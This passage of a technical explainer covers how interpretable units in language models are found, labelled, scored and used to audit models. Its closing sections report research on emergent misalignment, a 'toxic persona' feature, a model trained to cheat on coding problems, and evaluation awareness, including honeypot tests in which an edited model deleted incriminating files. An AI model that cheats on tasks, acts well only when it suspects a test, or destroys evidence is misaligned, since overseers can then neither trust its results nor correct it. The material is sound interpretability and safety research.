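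The comparison used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The team scored every unit by its estimated contribution to this preference, kept only the highest-scoring units working normally, and set the others to their average values. If $m$ is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one, then

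$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{chosen units}) - m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{no units})}$$

Suppose $m$ is 4 for the whole model, 0 with every unit at its average, and 3.8 with only the chosen units working. Faithfulness is then 0.95. The reverse test sets the chosen units to their averages and leaves the others alone. The score should drop to nearly zero if the team has found every unit that matters.

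Neurons measured before the mixing gave circuits (sets of units that together produce a behaviour) about 100 times smaller than the outputs did. With a standard method of estimating contributions, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed when the team switched to RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around the input in question. The model has 458,752 neurons, and with RelP about 200 were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, counting the same neuron separately at each token.

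This is good evidence that neurons can be as economical as SAE features, and the team got similar results on two Gemma 2 models. But the main test used four sentence templates about grammar, and the SAEs came from existing public collections, so a better SAE might do better. In a harder task, naming the capital of the state that a given city is in, the team found small groups of neurons for the intermediate step from city to state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. These results don't show that someone reading a neuron's entry would understand it.

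### The dispute over "already clean" networks

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, claims that people can understand most neurons. He co-wrote the 2020 work that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that he and others misread the evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

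A pole is presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be negative, so some inputs can push it up while others push it down. If that is what the term means, the 90% is a share of poles, not of neurons. If the clear poles were spread at random, both sides would be clear in about 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would have a different role on each side. A catalogue would then need two entries for each neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library* similarly has a separate reply for each direction.

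Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, he argues, it starts responding to new things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Under superposition, by contrast, the things that share a neuron would be unrelated.

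Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, *thezvi*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings in web addresses. The strings seemed unrelated until Cammarata decoded them and found more "pr" words. He also says that bigger models have narrower neurons, and he reports that models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, give results similar to those for Qwen.

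Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a Dobermann's face. These extra cases matter because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two objects, but a good explanation should also predict how the neuron responds to new ones. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. If so, a catalogue entry that said only "V shapes" would leave out useful information.

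In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. But the 2023 figure seems to have come from a stricter test. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons had written explanations that accounted for more than half the variance in their activations. A neuron can have one main meaning without meeting that threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the essay is a real advance, but he also warns that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable.

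Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, and that he called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* doesn't discuss Cammarata, but it helps show what the two may disagree about. It lists five standards that researchers use to judge whether a unit has a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or resists being split into smaller parts. The same unit can meet one standard and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron arguably fires on a coherent set of inputs once someone knows its history. But if later layers treat "iy" and "do it yourself"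 differently, splitting the neuron into two units would explain the model better.

The paper argues that only two standards define a single meaning: the unit corresponds to one variable that matters in the model's computation, and splitting it further wouldn't improve the explanation. A looser standard, "one main job", also allows the unit to have minor related jobs. This may be good enough for searching a catalogue, but it is riskier for editing, because a developer who switches off the unit to remove its main job also removes the minor ones.

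In the essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata partly answers Nanda. He writes that calling a neuron polysemantic often reflects the observer more than the neuron, and that asking whether a neuron has a single meaning is almost the wrong question. He prefers to ask what a neuron lets through to later layers and what it blocks. This is a reasonable way to study a network, but it makes the 90% figure harder to interpret, because counting neurons with one main job relies on the kind of question he wants to move away from.

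*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that much work on SAEs assumes that every unit stands for something a person could understand in isolation. If some units only make sense in relation to others, neither an SAE nor a neuron catalogue can give each unit a good label of its own.

Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The catalogue entries for both neurons would be accurate, but an auditor who read them separately would see nothing wrong.

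### Groups of neurons

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses combinations of neurons as its units. The team, mostly from Goodfire, ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million pieces of text and recorded the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups.

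They tested each group on new text. Removing a group should greatly change the model's prediction, while keeping it and removing the other neurons in the same layers should leave the prediction mostly intact. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

One group of six neurons makes the model choose words that begin with a vowel after "an". With the group removed, the model completed "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". The median divergence was 4.99. In the opposite test, the team kept only 10 of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, these six and four others that are active on almost every input. The median divergence was 0.053.

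The six neurons can also substitute for one another. One of them produces most of the effect when it is the only one left, yet removing it alone barely changes the prediction, and the same is true of each of the others. A catalogue based on removing neurons one at a time would therefore list almost no effect for any of the six, although together they control the behaviour. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

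The method found thousands of groups of neurons, but they cover only a small part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new texts, a group of at most 128 neurons explained at least one layer's contribution to the prediction, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of texts had a group that explained twelve or more layers. Of the groups that a language model classified, 42% relate to common phrases and another 20% suppress particular tokens. Fewer than 4% retrieve information or compute something. Auditors are more likely to want to know about behaviour such as dishonesty than about word choices such as "a" or "an".

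These figures are compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since a neuron can have a clear job even if the model uses hundreds of others alongside it. But they show how much a neuron catalogue might leave unexplained even if he is right. The true coverage could be higher, because the search covered only the last token of each text, put each neuron in only one group at any one setting, and probably missed some groups because it lacked relevant examples.

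Goodfire has since published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, co-authored by Cammarata. According to Shilov and colleagues, the paper finds that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also computes with few neurons at a time, and that short descriptions can predict when a neuron is strongly active. These predictions are useful, but they don't cover weak activations, where Nanda's objection may be stronger.

### Directions from labelled examples

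Instead of looking for the model's own units, a builder can start with a concept and find a direction for it. The simplest method takes two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and subtracts the average activations:

$$d = \text{average}(x \text{ with the concept}) - \text{average}(x \text{ without it})$$

If texts that flatter the user give average activations of (2, 5, 1), and similar texts without flattery give (2, 1, 1), the direction for flattery is the difference, $d = (0, 4, 0)$. Multiplying a new text's activations by the matching numbers in $d$ and adding the results gives a measure of its flattery. The direction depends as much on the comparison texts as on the examples, so if all the flattering texts were informal and the rest formal, $d$ would partly measure informality.

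Beaglehole and colleagues described a more elaborate version in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in 2026. They trained a program to predict from a model's activations whether a text contained a concept. They worked out which directions in the activations most affected the program's predictions, gave those directions more weight, and trained it again. They used the most influential direction as the concept's catalogue entry. They did this for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and kinds of expert, and found that the directions often worked across languages. Detectors built from the activations were also better at spotting problems such as hallucinations and toxic content than language models that judged the text directly.

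Labelled directions often do better than SAE features when someone already knows what to look for. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, cites a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, where SAEs did worse than even simple baselines.

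Labelled directions are also easier to maintain than SAE features. Subtracting averages involves no random seed, so anyone with the same model and texts will get the same direction. When a company updates its model, it can run the old texts through the new version to get a new direction for each label, whereas a newly trained SAE may have no feature that matches an old catalogue entry. Builders should publish their texts along with the directions. Another team with different texts might get a different direction for "flattery", and without the texts nobody could tell whether the teams disagreed about the model or about what counts as flattery.

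However, the model may not use a labelled direction in its computation. Its activations might contain enough information to tell flattering texts from others even if the model never uses it. Changing the activations along the direction and observing the output is a better test of whether the model uses the direction than detection alone.

The main drawback is that builders find only the concepts they thought to look for, and adding more examples of those concepts doesn't reveal others. Someone had to choose all 512 concepts in the *Science* paper. A safety team probably wouldn't think to write examples for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, or for another of the neurons Cammarata describes, which tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. Most such units are harmless, but the cause of an unexpected fault could be just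 as hard to guess.

Supervised SAEs are meant to combine the two approaches. *AlignSAE*, from 2025, trains an ordinary SAE, then continues training with labels so that some features represent concepts from a prepared list while the rest remain free to represent other things. This should reduce absorption for the labelled concepts, because training would penalize a "starts with S" feature that failed to activate on "short". The free features would still depend on the seed and the size of the SAE.

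### Mixing the units

A catalogue can include more than one kind of unit. For risks that a safety team can already name, such as flattery or help with weapons, labelled directions are probably the best start, because they require few resources and tend to detect their concepts well and keep working after model updates. SAE features and neurons are more useful for problems nobody has named, since neither requires a list of concepts in advance. The results on redundancy suggest cataloguing groups of neurons as well as single ones.

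Anyone who publishes SAE features could train a second SAE with a different seed and mark the features that appear in both. If Paulo and Belrose's figure is typical, about 70% of the entries in a large catalogue would be unmarked. An auditor would then know not to treat those entries as fixed parts of the model, though they could still be correct, because the second SAE might have divided the same activations differently.

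## Labelling, testing and searching catalogue entries

Whichever units a builder chooses, there are too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write most of the labels. An auditor who searches a catalogue depends on those labels and needs some idea of how far to trust them.

### Writing and scoring a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source labelling pipeline that much later work uses. The team ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked it what the excerpts had in common. A feature that activated on "return", "retreat" and "regression" was labelled as activating on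 words for movement or change, often a reversal.

Another language model, the scorer, then receives the label and some new excerpts without their activations. Its task depends on the test.

| Test | Task | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at every token | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | Decide whether an excerpt activates the feature anywhere | 0.59 | $588 |
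| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it | 0.69 | $676 |
| Embedding | Measure how similar the label and the excerpt are in meaning | 0.32 | $50 |

The human ratings cover only 81 labels, and the prices date from 2024. Detection and fuzzing reveal different mistakes in labels. For example, a feature might activate on the word "the" only in legal documents but be labelled "the word 'the'". This label scores well on fuzzing because it identifies the right tokens, but poorly on detection because nearly every excerpt contains "the" and the label doesn't mention legal documents.

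The team estimates that writing a million labels this way would cost about $200, while running detection on them would cost nearly $6,000. Builders therefore have a financial reason to publish labels without testing them.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in autointerpretability scores to how the pipeline is set up, so scores from two catalogues are hard to compare unless their builders used the same set-up. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids part of the problem by leaving out the label. In its intruder test, a judge looks for the one text that doesn't activate the feature among several that do. If the judge can find the intruder but the label scores badly, the feature probably has a recognizable pattern and needs a better label.

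### Weak activations and near misses

The easiest way to label a feature is to look at the texts that activate it most, but this can miss what activates it weakly. For example, a feature might activate strongly on penalty clauses in contracts and weakly on threats of any kind. Its top ten examples would all be contracts, so a language model would label it "penalty clauses", and someone worried about a model threatening users would not find the feature by searching for threats.

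Paulo and colleagues measured this effect on more than 500 features. Labels based on top examples were concise and good at rejecting texts that didn't activate the feature, but they missed many of the weaker activations. A builder who tests such labels only on other top examples won't notice these misses. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths scored better on average, although some were too broad to be useful.

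*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a reasonable compromise, giving its labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range of activations. The test examples come from separate articles and include up to 50 that activate the feature, again from across the range, and 50 random ones that don't. Two language models write labels and test each other's, which should make a label less likely to pass because of one model's biases. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the scorer has to predict roughly how strongly each document activates the feature, but the same model writes and tests the labels.

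The test is too easy if the texts on which the feature is inactive are chosen at random. If a feature activates only on insulin and its label is "medicine", a scorer will correctly reject texts about football and tax law, and the label will look accurate. A text about aspirin would show that the label is too broad. The *Massive Activations* protocol therefore also includes up to 50 near misses, which are texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active.

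Even an accurate label may fail to distinguish its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. On average, someone who had read a label would still be choosing among the equivalent of about seven features.

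Some of this overlap is harmless, because the 101 features come from two models and 18 layers, and an auditor can narrow a search by model and layer. But the label "plural nouns" also leaves out more important details. According to the experts' notes, some of these features are specific to algebra or to scientific writing.

A detection score can't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because "plural nouns" may predict all 101 features well. McCann proposes testing each label on pairs of texts, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature. A scorer that uses the label should give the first text the higher probability. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score,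 so builders may want to keep it for entries that an auditor intends to rely on.

McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems less useful, because a builder could raise the scores by rewording "plural nouns" slightly for each feature, without making any label more informative.

### Why a feature that looks accurate can be wrong 92% of the time

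Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 1,000,000 tokens. A feature activates on 90 of those 100 and on 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 tokens. The share of its activations that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

Suppose someone tests the feature on 100 tokens with the concept and 100 without it. It activates on about 90 of the first group and probably none of the second, where the expected number is 0.1. The feature looks excellent because the concept makes up half of the test tokens but only 0.01% of ordinary text.

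Common tests use mixtures that are almost as unrealistic. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, scores a label on 14 texts. It picks four that activate the feature, usually strongly, and ten at random. By contrast, the feature in the example activates on about one token in a thousand.

Someone can find the error easily by reading 100 of the feature's activations, picked at random from ordinary text, because only about eight will contain the concept. Reading only the strongest activations might not reveal the error, since those could be the correct ones. In that case, ignoring activations below a threshold would help. If 60 correct and 20 incorrect activations exceed the threshold, 75% of the remaining activations are correct, but the feature misses 40 of the 100 occurrences of the concept instead of 10.

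Whether 8% is good enough depends on the use. A token that activates the feature is about 800 times as likely as a random token to contain the concept, so the feature works well for choosing conversations for a person to read. It would be a poor automatic alarm, and switching it off would alter the model's activations on about 1,000 unrelated tokens for every 90 intended ones.

### Labels for what a feature does

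The tests so far concern what activates a feature. A developer also needs to know what the feature does to the output, as the "documentation" entry on Neuronpedia illustrates. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

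The team tried two ways of labelling a feature's effects. In the first, a language model summarizes the lists of promoted and suppressed tokens that many catalogue entries already contain. In the second, the team runs 32 short, random prompts through the model while holding the feature at a high value, then summarizes the tokens whose logits change most. The second method takes more computation, but it includes what the later layers do with the feature.

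To test the labels, the researchers had the model write texts with the labelled feature turned up, and separately with each of two random features turned up. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Labels based on activating texts usually did worse on this test than labels based on outputs, but were usually better at predicting what activates the feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

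But the activation test was lenient. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. The feature that is wrong 92% of the time would almost certainly pass.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model use words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of what activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more explainable effects on the output. Deleting low-scoring entries from a catalogue could therefore remove some of the entries that developers need most. It would be better to give each entry one label and score for what activates the feature, and another label and score for its effect on the output.

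### Describing features inside attribution graphs

A feature's role can also depend on the prompt. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a particular output and how they affected each other. Researchers usually group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and name them by hand. This can take one to two hours per graph.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the work for neurons. They calculate two profiles for each neuron on each prompt. If $m$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ the input at token $i$ and $y_j$ the logit of a possible next token, then

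$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

Each derivative measures how much a small change in one quantity affects another, and multiplying it by the first quantity's current value gives an estimate of that quantity's contribution. The system groups neurons that have similar profiles on both sides, and language models write and score a description of each side. The input profile can include words far back in the prompt, which matters because the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain neurons well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

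One test used eight groups that people had already identified in a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic input descriptions scored about as well as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and the automatic output descriptions scored better (0.81 against 0.65). But the system had an advantage over the expert because it kept the best of 20 attempts, chosen using the same kind of score.

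The team also studied a prompt that sometimes got the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful advice from 28% to 88%, as the label would suggest. Switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced the rate to zero, although its label suggested the rate would rise. That label may correctly describe the group's subject, but a developer who relied on it would have wrongly predicted the effect on safety.

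In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) describe a simpler method. They give GPT-5 mini written descriptions of the features in a graph and ask it to group them, which costs 3 to 61 cents per graph. On 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas, GPT-5 mini found a group for that step 97 times.

On 15 graphs that people had also annotated, a judge picked a group's member out of ten feature descriptions 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. This test gave the automatic method an advantage, because GPT-5 mini had formed the automatic groups from the same kind of descriptions. When the judge had to recognize activating texts instead, both kinds of group scored about 82%. In arithmetic problems, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew about.

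### What happens with an untrained model

A good score may show that a label is accurate without showing that the model learned anything interesting. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025, revised January 2026). They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

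In many settings, especially with larger models, the trained and random versions got similar scores. Several other standard measures of SAE quality were also similar. The gap was wider for small models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could separate trained and random one-layer models.

A random network can score well because it still processes the same word consistently. It produces a related pattern of activations each time "insulin" appears, and an SAE can learn a feature for that pattern. The label "the word 'insulin'" is then correct. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random numbers for every token, so that repeated words no longer had anything in common, and scores dropped almost to chance.

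The trained models did differ in their later layers, where features activated on a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random models mostly activated on one or a few. The researchers treat this as a preliminary sign of more abstract features. Their tests cover only one family of models and one collection of text.

A null comparison uses a case where the claimed effect should be absent. A proper one must randomize what the claim is about and keep everything else the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that randomizing the SAE and randomizing the model test different explanations for a good score.

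| Claim | What to randomize | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes this feature | The label, by swapping in another feature's | The feature, texts and scorer |
| Training the SAE helped | The SAE's weights | The trained model |
| The model learned this feature | The model's weights | Its architecture and the typical size of its weights; the SAE's training |
| The feature has this effect on the output | The direction of the edit | The model and the strength of the edit |

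The typical size of the weights matters in the third row because it affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Training can change this size, so Heap and colleagues also made random versions of the model whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones. In every row, both sides should use the same texts, labelling model, scorer and rules for choosing features, with several random seeds. It also makes sense to compare features that activate about equally often and to publish the full range of scores, because an average over many simple features could hide a few complex learned ones.

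Paulo and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for features' effects on the model's output. Features from a trained SAE scored clearly differently from those of a random SAE and from real features with randomly assigned labels. Tests of these effects therefore seem more promising than fuzzing as evidence that a feature matters, but each test requires the model to generate new text.

### From a worry to candidate entries

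An auditor starts with a worry, such as "the model hides bad news from customers", and has to find the relevant catalogue entries. The obvious method is to search the labels. An embedding model turns the worry and each label into lists of numbers, and the search returns the labels whose numbers are most similar to the worry's. This can find a feature labelled "withholding information" even though the label shares no words with the query. It would probably miss a relevant feature labelled "reassuring phrases in business emails", so an auditor should also search for descriptions of what the model might write while hiding bad news. If the catalogue has output labels, the search should include them.

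An auditor can search for features by example, without relying on labels. The auditor collects replies that hide bad news and similar replies that don't, runs both sets through the model, and ranks features by how much their activations differ between the two. As with labelled directions, the two sets should differ only in the behaviour of interest.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, developed an efficient version of feature search for an image generator, SDXL-Turbo. The method, called semantic search, requires example images, not just a word. To find features for cats, the system generates images of cats and other objects, and another model marks where the object is in each image. The system then scores each feature by its share of the total activation inside cats minus its share inside other objects, so a feature with 6% inside cats and 1% inside other objects scores 0.05.

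The system then searches for the smallest set of top features, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier tell cat from background with at least 95% of the accuracy it has with all features. It repeatedly halves the range of possible set sizes, so it tests only about six or seven of them. Comparing regions within the same image removes differences in style and setting. An auditor of a language model could similarly mark the evasive sentences in a reply and compare them with the rest.

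ESSI needs about 9,000 times less computation to select features than SAeUron, an earlier method, but two other methods that Baker tested need equally little and give similar results. ESSI came second to SAeUron at removing objects from images. Its better removal results relied on a computationally intensive search for the right edit strength, which reduces its computational advantage to a factor of about eight.

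An auditor who isn't sure what to look for can also browse. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) sorted SAE features into 270 groups, or "parcels", by how they respond to a wide range of tasks. They gave the parcels names such as "Contradiction Analysis" and linked them to broader capabilities, which belong to four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application. An auditor could start with a capability and work down to individual features.

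Several tests support the groups. Texts that strongly activate the same parcel were more similar in meaning than texts from different parcels (0.64 against 0.43), and parcel descriptions predicted activations on new data better than random groups did. Suppressing the parcels linked to a capability hurt the model's answers more than suppressing unrelated ones. This makes the atlas a plausible guide to where to look. But the researchers chose the tasks and the four levels, and a fault that none of the tasks brings out could easily have no parcel of its own.

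Relevant entries can still be missing from all these results. In one SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated on the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, so the pipeline had nothing to label. The share was 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output descriptions to find texts that activate some seemingly dead features. Excerpts of 32 tokens are also too short for features that track something over a long conversation, such as, perhaps, a model's gradual attempts to mislead someone.

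Splitting and absorption hide other entries, and *DECODE* (2026) points out that testing features one at a time doesn't reveal absorption. When a worry is important, an auditor should therefore run examples of the bad behaviour through the model and inspect every strongly active feature, including those with irrelevant labels or none. This still misses anything in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so finding no relevant feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't have the problem.

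## Using a feature catalogue in a model audit

Searching a catalogue gives an auditor a list of candidate features, and most of them will have nothing to do with the fault. To find the ones that matter, the auditor has to treat each label as a guess and test it on the model. For the earlier worry that a model hides bad news from customers, an audit could go like this:

1. State the behaviour precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a reply shows it. "Hides bad news" might become "leaves out a delay or price rise that appears in the customer's file when the customer asks about the order".
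2. Find the features that are active in replies that show the behaviour.
3. Compare them with matched harmless replies, as in a search by example. The harmless replies should also come from files with bad news in them, because otherwise the list will fill up with features for delays and price rises.
4. Change each remaining feature. If it is a cause, turning it down should make the omissions rarer and turning it up should make them more common, while unrelated answers stay the same. Changing random features by the same amount gives a baseline.
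5. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the catalogue, such as training examples that reward evasive replies, or new prompts on which the explanation predicts an omission.

The comparison alone doesn't show that a feature affects the model's behaviour. A feature for apologetic language, for example, might be active in every evasive reply without influencing what the model leaves out. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, therefore count an active feature as evidence only if something else supports it, such as a change in behaviour when they edit the feature. This last step matters because the earlier ones all rely on the same SAE and the same labels.

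### The toxic persona feature

The clearest example of most of this procedure is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Betley and colleagues had discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI team looked for the features responsible.

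They first showed that the effect wasn't specific to code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of bad advice from a single domain, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked the copy trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on good advice gave no such answers. They measured the behaviour with 44 prompts and a grading model that counted only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. They then read a sample of the high-scoring answers themselves.

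Next they took an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and calculated how much each feature changed on the 44 prompts:

$$\Delta_i = \text{average}(f_i \text{ after fine-tuning}) - \text{average}(f_i \text{ before fine-tuning})$$

The researchers kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases and turned each one up in the original GPT-4o. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent. Turning these ten down made the misaligned copies less misaligned.

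The most powerful of the ten was feature #10, so called because its increase was the tenth largest. It responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role, so the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others respond to sarcasm. None of the nine features with larger increases made the final ten, so an auditor who ranked features only by their increase would have started with nine wrong ones.

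Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learns many characters from its original training text, including toxic ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a toxic character, so fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen that character and bring out its other behaviour too. Some evidence for this doesn't involve the SAE. When the team rewarded a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code, the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning.

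Feature #10 also gave an early warning. It was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the copies still scored zero for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In a separate test, #10 was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored zero on the 44 prompts but had become more deceptive in other ways.

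Retraining the misaligned copy for 35 small steps on secure code (120 examples, by the paper's count) reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Short retraining is therefore a serious alternative to editing the feature.

Other researchers have since partially replicated the result in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, finding features for villains and for gaslighting (*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*). *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) improves the comparison by cancelling out changes that come from the subject of the training data. For example, a feature for engines will probably become more active in any model trained on car advice, good or bad, so this method removes it from the list.

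The same paper also keeps the 200 features that fell the most. This is sensible because a fault can come from something the model has lost. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the feature that weakened most in misaligned models, relative to controls, was one for explanatory content. Turning it back up cut misalignment to below 1%, yet an auditor who searched the catalogue only for sinister labels would have missed it.

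All these studies needed a version of the model from before the fault appeared, which an outside auditor may not have. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead uses attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy audit. They already knew the bad behaviour, a grading model could detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow enough for the cause to be one of the largest changes in the model. To see how much the audit depended on knowing the behaviour, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so an auditor who read those 100 entries might well have noticed them. But the team doesn't know how an auditor would test causation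 without a behaviour to measure.

### Features in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, uses features to investigate evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the test, its results would be poor evidence of how it behaves with real users.

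The team trained an SAE on a snapshot of Sonnet from partway through its later training, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model into acts such as deleting audit evidence, the feature that increased most was "fake or suspicious content". Features for machine-generated text, fictional content, and rationalism and AI safety also ranked in the top ten on at least one of the misalignment tests. So did features for JavaScript code and for colons in data files, which shows that a comparison like this also brings up a lot of irrelevant material. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

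The team then turned down these four features, six others related to fiction or simulation, and four labelled directions, one at a time.

| Test | Unedited Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions after an edit | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the edit | About 11% |
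| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

In the honeypots, turning down ten random features by the same amount produced no misaligned actions, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. But the team chose the edit strengths by trial and error to get visible effects. In one case the edited model deleted incriminating files without reasoning first, and Anthropic concedes that the edit may simply have damaged its reasoning. This result didn't need a catalogue, because the edit used a labelled direction calculated from one sentence about an AI in a test and another about an AI in a conversation.

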